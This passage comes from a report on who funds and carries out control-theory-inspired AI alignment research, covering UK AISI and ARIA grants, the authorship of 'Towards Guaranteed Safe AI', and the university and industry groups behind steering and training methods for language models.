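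UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* also invites proposals on topics it has no heading for, if they address the same problems. The fund received more than 800 applications and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, out of a total of £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields. One of its three sample projects is fairly close to control engineering. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make training results easier to predict and steer.

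ARIA's theory grants also went largely to fields other than control theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes work on probabilistic logic in Tallinn, category theory in Manchester and programming-language types in Kent. The programme follows the method of control engineering, but much of its mathematics comes from theoretical computer science.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has 17 authors, only one of whom, Christian Szegedy of xAI, listed an AI company as his affiliation. Most of the others were at universities, and a few, such as Alessandro Abate at Oxford and Sanjit Seshia at Berkeley, work on verified controllers and autonomous vehicles. Perrier wrote his paper alone, at a centre for quantum software in Sydney.

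University groups in control and robotics also did much of the work on language models described in earlier sections. Paulo Tabuada at UCLA co-wrote the proof about steering the first token, and Masaki Inoue's group at Keio University built the token filter. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton built ReGuard, and Glen Chou's group at Georgia Tech developed Activation-LQR. In industry, Apple researchers developed *GenCtrl*, and Stefano Soatto studied the controllability of chatbots while at Amazon. The leading AI laboratories contributed mostly to the work on training. Ziegler and colleagues introduced the adaptive KL penalty while at OpenAI, and Joshua Achiam helped develop PID multipliers there.
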